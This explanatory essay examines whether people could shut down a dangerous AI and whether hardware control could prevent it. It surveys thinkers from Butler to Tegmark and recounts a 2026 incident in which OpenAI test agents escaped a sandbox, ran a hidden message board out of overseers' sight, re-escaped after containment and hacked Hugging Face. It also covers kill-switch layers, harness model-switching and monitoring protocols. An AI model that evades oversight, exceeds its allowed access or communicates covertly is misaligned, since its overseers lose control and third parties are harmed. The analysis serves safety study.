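# Would people destroy a dangerous AI, and could its control of hardware stop them?

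## The claim, the reply and the terms

Shutdown is one of the oldest proposed safeguards against dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents argue that if an AI system began to threaten people, they would switch it off or, if that failed, destroy it. Critics reply that a capable enough system could stop them, most completely by taking over its own hardware. It would run and redesign the machines it needs, and eventually build and repair them without human help. The dispute is about both engineering and human behaviour, and it is more confusing because "switch off", "destroy" and "the AI" can each mean several things.

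### What there is to switch off

Physically, an AI system consists of a file and some machines. The file contains the model's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. The best chips for this are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with a heavy supply of electricity and cooling. When someone asks a question on a phone, the model answers it from a data centre, so turning off the phone has no effect on the model. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starts from this point.

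A simple chatbot only returns text. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. An agent with the right permissions can therefore operate computers, including, in principle, the ones it runs on. A model's weights are also easy to copy, so one model may run as thousands of copies at once, in several countries, and stopping one copy does not stop the others.

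Shutdown means stopping a system in a way that somebody can reverse. The weights stay on a disk, so the system can be started again later. Destruction means removing the ability to run it again, either by erasing every copy of the weights or by wrecking the hardware it needs. Shutdown is easier to decide on because a false alarm causes only an outage, but somebody might switch the system back on. Destruction prevents that but involves a much greater loss, and erasure fails if even one backup is overlooked.

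Whether people could stop AI also depends on how much of it they are trying to stop. A company that turns off one of its own models leaves every other model working and requires little from the rest of the world. Stopping AI as a whole would require every developer and every government to give it up, including those who feel no threat. So even if a company could turn off its own product, that doesn't show that the world could agree to do without AI.

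### Both sides at their strongest

The best case for the claim rests on an AI system's dependence on people, not on human courage or foresight. People supply the electricity, cooling, replacement parts and network connections it needs. Because the system needs all of these to keep running, an opponent may need to interrupt only one to stop it. Several groups have some means of shutting it down (the company's engineers, the data centre's staff, the electricity supplier, the state), so one group's refusal would not necessarily save it. The people who profit from the system would also suffer in any catastrophe, which ought to matter more to them than the revenue.

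People often confuse two different replies. One is that the system could copy itself, and *Can we just pull the plug?* makes a strong version of this argument. A smarter-than-human system would conceal its plans until it could get out. By the time its operators noticed, it might have code running in a rogue state's data centre, or smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers. Companies are also slow to turn off a source of income. The system would not need to own or build any hardware to escape this way. It would hide on computers that people built and still power, and that people could in principle find and turn off.

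The reply from hardware control goes further. If AI systems ran the power stations, chip factories and repair robots that kept them going, people would have nothing to withhold from them. The one-sided need that the claim rests on would be gone, and people would have to resort to force. This reply is much more decisive than the other if its premise holds, but the premise is also far harder to satisfy.

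### From Butler's machines to Tegmark's

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made the claim most bluntly in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch on 13 June 1863. He called for immediate "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the letter. Nine years later, Butler imagined a country that had fought this war in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel that grew out of the letter.

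In the novel a scholar persuades the Erewhonians that machines are evolving far faster than animals or plants ever did. He admits that the existing machines are harmless and fears only what they are turning into. He also sees that machines depend on people. Stokers feed engines as cooks feed human beings, and engines need human help to reproduce, just as red clover needs the bumblebee. But he reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost all its machines and the knowledge to make more. So the Erewhonians compromise and destroy everything invented in the preceding 271 years, including a mangle popular with washerwomen that they had argued over for years. Civil war follows and reportedly halves the population. The victors wreck the more complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and treatises. About three centuries later, when tempers have cooled, antiquaries collect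 the surviving fragments and work out what the machines had done.

Butler's satire is not evidence of how real people would behave, but he identified some of the difficulties well. His machines never fight back, and only other people resist their destruction. Although the destruction is thorough, the knowledge of how to rebuild the machines survives.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, brought up the power switch in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He granted for the sake of argument that the switch would work, since his subject was human pride, not survival. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*. Historians still disagree about how far he was joking, and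 he did not explain in either passage how the switch might fail.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave part of an explanation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that the machines of Butler's day involved only power, but those of 1960 also involved some thinking and communication. He argued that they could exceed some of their designers' limitations, which could make them both effective and dangerous. If he was right, the designers may not know in advance when to switch them off.

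In the book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark defines advanced life partly by its ability to design its own hardware. The book's opening argument appears in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* Tegmark defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and he classifies it by how much of itself it can design. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution produced both their hardware, such as a sugar sensor and the flagella they swim with, and their software, such as the rule for changing direction when the sugar concentration falls. Humans are Life 2.0, because they design much of their software by learning but can change little about their bodies, though false teeth, artificial knees and pacemakers might make them Life 2.1. Life 3.0 would design both its hardware and its software.

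In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Tegmark's book has little on redesigning hardware and is mostly about AI that rewrites its own software very fast. In the book's opening story, a system does this four times in five hours. The distinction matters for shutdown because a system that has rewritten its software may be far cleverer than before but still run in somebody's data centre. Tegmark's definition also leaves a gap between designing hardware and making it. Bacteria design nothing, but people have failed to eradicate most harmful ones because bacteria repair themselves and multiply.

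Oliver Sourbut came to the subject from the practical end. Officials at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office had asked him whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous, and he wrote up his answer as *Can't we just unplug it?* He puts to one side whether a system would have reasons to stay on (it might do better at its task that way) and looks at the mechanics. Six properties, in his account, make a thing hard to unplug:

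- **Rapidity.** It gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility.** People fail to see its power, or the harm it tends towards.
- **Robustness.** It has no single point of failure. Software engineers already plan for somebody pulling the power supply on some of their machines.
- **Dependence.** Other things that people value fail along with it.
- **Defence.** It can draw on weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
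- **Expansionism.** It copies itself or grows.

A system does not need all six, and enough of any one may suffice. Sourbut expected the earliest trouble to come from dependence, caused as much by people's emotional attachment to AI companions as by economic need. None of the six requires an AI to design or build hardware.

### Five conditions

People would succeed in stopping a dangerous AI system only if five things held together:

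1. They notice the danger in time.
2. Those with the power to act decide to use it.
3. They can reach every copy of the system and the hardware it runs on.
4. The system does not stop them.
5. It stays off.

The claim needs all five conditions to hold, so the reply succeeds if any one of them fails. If, for illustration, each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This shows how a claim can be shaky even when each of its assumptions is fairly safe. But nobody has measured the real probabilities, and any long chain of conditions looks weak when calculated this way. The calculation also leaves out the fact that people can try more than once.

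The reply should be examined in the same way. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path from an AI failure to a lasting catastrophe into steps, including the failure of effective intervention, and ask for separate evidence for each. For example, an AI's being brilliant at mathematics is not evidence that it could keep its own electricity on.

Sourbut's properties hinder a shutdown at different stages. Rapidity and imperceptibility make it harder to notice danger in time. Slowness can do the same. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people gradually losing influence through delegation, with no single incident to raise the alarm. Dependence affects the decision to act, so it matters who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" would be, a question Sourbut raises but does not fully answer. Butler gives the example of an engine driver who can stop his engine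 whenever he pleases, though other people have largely fixed when he will want to. Robustness and expansionism increase the number of places people have to reach and make it harder to keep a system off, since one surviving copy can restart the rest. Defence means that the system directly resists being shut down.

### Three degrees of hardware control

Hardware control is an AI system's power over the machines it runs on. It comes in three degrees, and a system can have one without the others.

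*Operating* hardware means running machines that already exist, for example by dividing work among chips, adjusting the cooling or restarting a server. A household thermostat operates a boiler in this sense. It can turn the boiler on and off but cannot repair it.

*Designing* hardware means working out what the next machine should be like. For example, an architect can design a house by drawing it, but the house provides no shelter until builders construct it.

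*Producing and repairing* hardware means making the machines and replacing their parts when they fail. A dandelion does something similar when it grows back from the root after a gardener pulls off the top, and when it spreads by seed. The fullest form of this degree of control is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves indefinitely without human labour.

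None of this has much effect on the first two conditions. A system with a chip factory is no harder to recognise as dangerous than one without, and probably easier, because factories and power stations are difficult to hide. The exception is at the lowest degree of control, where a system that operates the monitoring equipment might falsify what its overseers see. Whether people decide to act depends mainly on how much they rely on the system, and they can come to rely on one that controls no hardware. A hospital, for example, may come to depend on a model that runs entirely on a supplier's machines.

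Hardware control matters for the other three conditions. A system that operates computers might start copies of itself on other machines, or block a stop command that has to pass through software it runs. It could not prevent a technician from shutting it down at the circuit breaker unless it also operated the doors or some backup supply. Designing hardware has no effect until somebody builds it. A new chip might lack a working off switch (any prepared means of shutdown, whether in software, chips or power supply), but the people who check and manufacture the chip would have to miss the omission or accept it. Control of production and repair is the serious threat. It adds sites that people must reach, and it undermines the last condition most directly, because a system that can rebuild what people destroy does not stay off.

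No system starts out with factories, however. Until it has them, it needs human suppliers, who can stop it by ordinary means. Its control of hardware could therefore defeat people only if they missed the danger or declined to act on it while the system built the machinery, or if they built the machinery themselves and handed it over for profit. Butler's scholar thought the second more likely. He described people adding daily to the self-regulating power of their engines, believing it was in their interest.

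## Whether people would recognise the danger and act

The best evidence on whether people notice a dangerous AI system in time, and then stop it, comes from an accident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. Without being asked to, agents in the test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explains the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to pass the test. They had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

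### The road to the break-in

The first signs date from 8 May, when OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent in a training run an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran so that agents could fetch software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent, which needed a protein database it could not reach, saved a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the database if they found it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet, partly by using what they had read on the message board.

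Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents getting forbidden internet access, but training continued. The research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face received part of its training while the board was open.

On 26 June agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent traffic continued for another week, until it knocked Artifactory out late on 4 July. This time the responders found that the agents had created their own account and installed their own software. They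 took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were online again. They had rebuilt the message board out of folder names, and on 10 July one of them posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that it had found in a public dataset. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets. Less than 13 hours after running code on the first, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

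Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, because they were the ones its attacker had taken. OpenAI learned from this, on 20 July, that the attacker was probably its own. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

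The dates in OpenAI's report give the following delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and the internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack (20 July) | About 55 days |
| Staff decide not to stop the run (27 June) | The attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | 14 days |
| The attack begins (11 July) | Hugging Face announces it (16 July) | 5 days |
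| The attack begins (11 July) | OpenAI connects its agents with it (20 July) | 9 days |
| The alert about OpenAI's own systems (19 July) | First containment measures (20 July) | 1 day |
| First containment measures (20 July) | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the model family (29 July) | 9 days |

Most of the delay came from the time staff took to understand what they had seen, rather than from slow monitoring. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and staff acted quickly after the last one. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served the message board. The June alert did not alarm the people who read it, presumably because it showed agents hacking during a hacking test. As late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped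 that the board existed or why it mattered, though other people in the company had seen it six weeks earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both "missed and failed to act on" the warnings. These are different failures, and the 27 June decision was a failure to act. According to OpenAI's own chronology, its staff saw the board twice before the attack and did not treat it as a reason to stop. This is more worrying than the account by the blogger thezvi, who wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI detected the board only after the attack.

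Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June. Still, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a story in which its staff let the problem pass, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

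Hugging Face was one of several victims. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, an article in Chinese about the industry's proposals to slow down, mentions that AI companies' agents also got into American and Australian government websites. Agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been public knowledge for eight weeks. A government cannot respond to an intrusion it doesn't know about, though a developer can still stop its own agents without the government's help.

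### Not knowing who did it

For several days Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but did not know whose it was. A government could find itself in the same position with far more at stake, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, has simulated this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them senior enough to count as principals, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix ranged from eleven officials and no analysts in the fourth run to one official and eleven analysts in the third. Each group spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which recommends a course of action to the president.

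In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, which have since spread through systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

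The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks before the agents spread further. If a government mistook a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one, mobilising against China would lose time and antagonise the country whose help it needed.

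The players did find some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, so uncertainty did not always make them cautious.

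In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline, and many thought that a rogue AI as widespread as the one in the second turn might be nearly impossible to deal with. It is easier to be willing to shut machines down in an exercise, where nobody loses power or water. The players also wanted better estimates of how their emergency measures would affect society, which suggests that real officials would hesitate before using them.

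The exercise made the players' task easier by having someone tell them, correctly, after only a week that AI agents were responsible. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had its own logs and the victim's help. A government would have to get much of its information from the owners of the affected networks, as the players pointed out.

### What the developers stopped

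OpenAI's response was narrow at first. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and they had locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. It later considered each piece of work separately before allowing it to resume, and attached restrictions.

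Wider pauses followed. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and that the company called the pause a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, over safety concerns. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

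OpenAI did stop work more than once, at some expense, but twice within three months it tightened its controls, started again and then had another escape. In July the agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed. To meet the second condition, people must decide not only to stop but also when it is safe to resume, and the pressure to get back to work is greatest at that point.

On 30 November both companies made statements about slowing down, and this time no accident had prompted Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion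 of one prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into making later models more capable.

The delay is partial. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to working on safety and security, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

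Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He added that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe safe AI was possible, it would stop. Nobody outside the company can check such a promise in advance, and he did not say in that essay what evidence would change his mind. But his views had already changed that year. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough and that progress itself had to slow.

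OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, came a few hours later from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that reliably pursues the aims people intend) might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, people could fail to recognise the danger even if they saw every alert, because they could no longer judge what they were looking at.

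### Reasons to expect inaction

Pessimists argue that people find reasons not to believe what they see. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can we just pull the plug?*, point to tests in which models planned to steal their own weights. The companies kept the models online and found a reason to dismiss each incident, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Each excuse may have been right at the time, but companies can keep using the same excuses as models improve, until one of them is wrong. By then the model may be good enough to escape.

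The decision of 27 June fits this account well, since the activity was discounted because it belonged to a test. OpenAI's decision to take a model offline in July fits less well, because it was more than a gesture. But that model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to sell, so the company lost no subscriptions by switching it off. Similarly, Anthropic's six-week delay affected a model that did not exist yet. These decisions show that a company will give up time and some of its lead, but they are weak evidence that it would withdraw a product that millions of people pay for.

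Users may not want a dangerous AI shut down. The case of GPT-4o supports, on a small scale, Sourbut's worry about attachment to AI companions. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a chatbot model with a notably warm manner, with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a favourite collaborator, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed objections, so the protest delayed the model's retirement by about six months. However, nobody was claiming that GPT-4o was about to seize power. Users who believed that a model endangered their lives might feel differently, though some would probably refuse to believe that it was dangerous.

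Competition provides a more lasting motive. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen if Anthropic's researchers concluded that a new model was unsafe while the company was two months ahead of its rivals. The essay says Anthropic's safety policy would require the company to delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead was gone. Meanwhile, it would lose perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. The essay predicts that Anthropic would try the cheapest fixes first instead of halting its training runs at once.

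The $2 billion is a guess in a piece of fiction, and the one real observation so far suggests the opposite. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after it had listed them on the stock market. This doesn't prove that investors like pauses, because the shares were recovering from a fall and UA.News reports that a broker had issued a favourable rating the same day. Investors were also judging a planned six-week delay with the company's existing products still on sale, which is very different from an open-ended halt after a frightening discovery.

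Competition can also undermine a pause that everybody wants. If rival companies agreed among themselves to slow down, the law might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked American lawmakers whether it would be legal. Some people also question whether the companies that call for caution are part of the solution. Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices fashionable and its competitors adopt them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead by example, which induces others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that being ahead also accelerates the field.

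### Reasons to expect action

Despite all this, the companies did stop things. Anthropic's November delay is the most telling example, because a company that acts only when embarrassed would have had no reason to announce it. The UA.News article cites a less flattering explanation from the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the developers because each new model costs far more than the last and investors would like to see a path to profit. He may well be right, but then the pessimists are partly wrong, because commercial interest does not always push companies to go faster. Some companies do benefit from speed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

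Public opinion has also become less favourable to the industry. The Business Times attributes the improved prospects for AI safety legislation in the United States to growing public worry about AI and the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, argues that businesses lose power over an issue as it becomes politically important. But stricter rules for AI companies are popular partly because they seem to require no sacrifice from voters, and supporting them does not mean agreeing to give up the services those companies provide.

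People could avoid some of the hesitation by deciding in advance, while they are calm, when to shut a system down, as they do with some older technologies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares AI with stock markets, where regulators have arranged for trading to halt in certain conditions, and with nuclear reactors, which have an emergency shutdown known as a SCRAM. A rule that any unexplained network scan ends the test would have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, whatever the on-call staff thought of the scan. It would also have ended many harmless runs, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, and staff who grow tired of false alarms tend to loosen the rule.

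Gruetzemacher recommends such circuit breakers for accidents that end once somebody breaks the connection sustaining them. He does not think they are enough against an AI that deliberately undermines human control and adapts to each countermeasure. For that he wants a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, the last of which could include shutting down electricity supplies. People would be reluctant to authorise this, but he argues that they would be more willing if they knew that food, medicine and power supplies had been prepared to keep the harm manageable. That is a conjecture about officials' behaviour, though the RAND players' request for estimates of the side effects lends it some support. If he is right, the decision to act depends on preparations made long before any alarm.

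He also warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. The attack on Hugging Face was nearly that fast. Thirteen hours is short enough that agents that began in the evening could be administrators by the time the day shift had read its messages.

### Willing and unwilling developers

In every pause described so far, the company that stopped the work owned or rented the machines, employed the engineers and wanted to stop. These pauses are good evidence that executives will sometimes accept a competitive loss for the sake of safety, that their engineers will carry out the order, and that the company will still be in business afterwards. This evidence doesn't help much with a developer that disagrees about the danger, or recognises it and carries on anyway.

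To stop an unwilling developer, outsiders would first have to know what it was doing, and the record on this is poor. Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know where it came from until OpenAI, which had the other half of the evidence, got in touch. An unwilling developer would not do that. Outsiders would also need the authority to intervene against a company that could dispute the evidence, go to court or appeal to its customers. Amodei accepts that voluntary measures will not bind everybody and says that only legislation can ensure wide compliance, so he wants regulators to be able to block a dangerous model.

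Legislation applies only in the country that passes it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability may be developed within a jurisdiction, and suggests that it might be good to start with domestic rules, before any international agreement. Such rules could restrain an unwilling American company but would not directly restrain a foreign one. Fear of foreign developers is among Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether, so unwilling developers also limit what willing ones are prepared to do.

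A willing developer has a much easier task, but it can still fail to shut down every version of a model. In July, OpenAI had strong reasons to find all the running versions of its research models, and it mobilised the whole company, with outside experts helping. On 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Six days later they found another version still running, which nobody had noticed because it had so little traffic.

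## How a running system is switched off, and what stops with it

In July OpenAI seems to have had no tool for finding and halting every test of a given kind at once. In its August technical report, OpenAI lists such a tool among the things it was still building. Responders had to cancel tests, delete accounts, cut connections and lock up weights separately. These measures work at different levels, and the level chosen determines how many uninvolved users also lose service.

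Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent starts sending money to accounts that nobody recognises. The clerk who started the agent can end the session. The bank can cancel the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let it use other people's services). The developer can stop serving the model. The operator of the computing cluster (a group of machines managed as one) can halt everything on it, and the data centre's staff can cut the power or the network connection. Ending the session disrupts almost nothing else, but cutting the power also stops the work of unrelated companies.

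| Layer | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What survives | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The user, or the company running the agent | Seconds, if the agent's software obeys | The model, other sessions, and anything the agent has already set going elsewhere | Only the task in hand |
| The agent's credentials | The owner of each account, and the service that issued them | Minutes per account, once somebody knows which accounts it uses | The agent itself, and any accounts it has made without permission | Other programs that share the credentials |
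| The model's service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | At most 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs, by its own account | The weights, the agent's software and other developers' models | Every product that relies on the model |
| A computing cluster | The cluster's operator | Quick to halt, slow to clean if agents have broken in | Other clusters, and data on disks | Every job on the cluster |
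| A data centre's power | The building's operator; the electricity company for the mains supply only | Seconds at the breakers, if the backup supply goes off too | Stored weights and every other site | Every customer's work in the building |
| The network | The building's operator for one site; thousands of separate companies for the internet | Quick for one site | Programs already running on the disconnected machines | Everything that needs the connection |

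An unsigned draft guide from AI Investigations (2026) advises revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting the network, and then suspending the agent. This cuts the agent off from the outside world but keeps its memory intact, so investigators can find out what it was doing. The order is sensible for the invoice agent but riskier for an agent that is good at hacking, which keeps running during the first two steps and can look for another way out. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet three days later.

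Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory, a package service those agents had broken into. According to OpenAI, the later agents used these to make themselves administrators again. They would still have had these tools if the first model had been switched off by then.

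Companies now sell switches for the first two layers. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and that it also blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no outside test of this.

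ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79 per cent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way of shutting down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. Kiteworks is in the security business, so it has an interest in alarming results. An untested method may still work, but an organisation that relies on one might not find out until an emergency.

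### Why there is no single plug

In a USA Today article that the Arizona Daily Star reprinted, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says that a kill switch at the scale of a data centre "could be trivially easy", because somebody could cut the power or block the internet access. The electricity company could not shut one down as easily from outside, because data centres are designed to survive a power cut. Batteries carry the load until diesel generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. The building's staff know where all the switches are, so backup power is an obstacle mainly to people acting without their cooperation.

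But a large AI service usually runs from several data centres. Software sends each request to a site with room for it, and if one site fails, the requests go to the others. Companies do this so that a fire or flood doesn't interrupt the service, but it also means that a technician at one site cannot shut the service down. The company that runs all the sites can, as long as it has a reliable way to give the order everywhere.

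Agent software makes an AI system harder to switch off because it can change models. Developers call this software the harness, and it gives the model instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in a piece reprinted by the Arizona Daily Star that if OpenAI cuts off the connection, the harness can switch to Anthropic, then to a model hosted by Amazon or Google, and then to a Chinese one. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run on any computer. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop such a system.

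That goes too far, because each supplier on Nguyen's list can close an account, somebody has to pay the bills, and a harness without a model does nothing. A replacement model may not carry on where the last one left off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that even in July, some of the agents that found the message board decided the hacking was unethical and kept out of it. Nguyen's argument is strongest for a harness that runs a freely available model on its own machine, since no supplier can then refuse it. To stop an ordinary commercial agent, the suppliers would need to warn each other which accounts to close, and do so faster than the harness can work through the list.

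The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot makes a similar distinction in *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP article published by NDTV. Whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. If the agent has spread beyond its original machines, people have to stop every copy, device by device.

### OpenAI's brakes

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it would stop its models, because it has needed to work this out more often. Before the break-in, much depended on how on-call staff interpreted an alert. In August, the company changed the procedure for cases where they are unsure.

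OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

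On 27 June, staff could let the hacking test continue without showing that it was safe. If the new rule had been in force and the alert had been graded severe, they would have had to clear the alert within half an hour or stop the test. They might still have cleared it, because the rule covers staff who are unsure but not those who are confident and wrong.

The two half-hours add up to an hour, well under the nearly 13 hours that the agents took to become administrators at Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. However, the company improved those monitors using what it learned from investigating the incident, so they should do well on it. They also rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and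 elsewhere has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's motives. OpenAI says it trains its models in a way that minimises the chance that they learn to lie in their reasoning.

The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. In August OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For Astra, the more capable model it released in September, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model had any tools.

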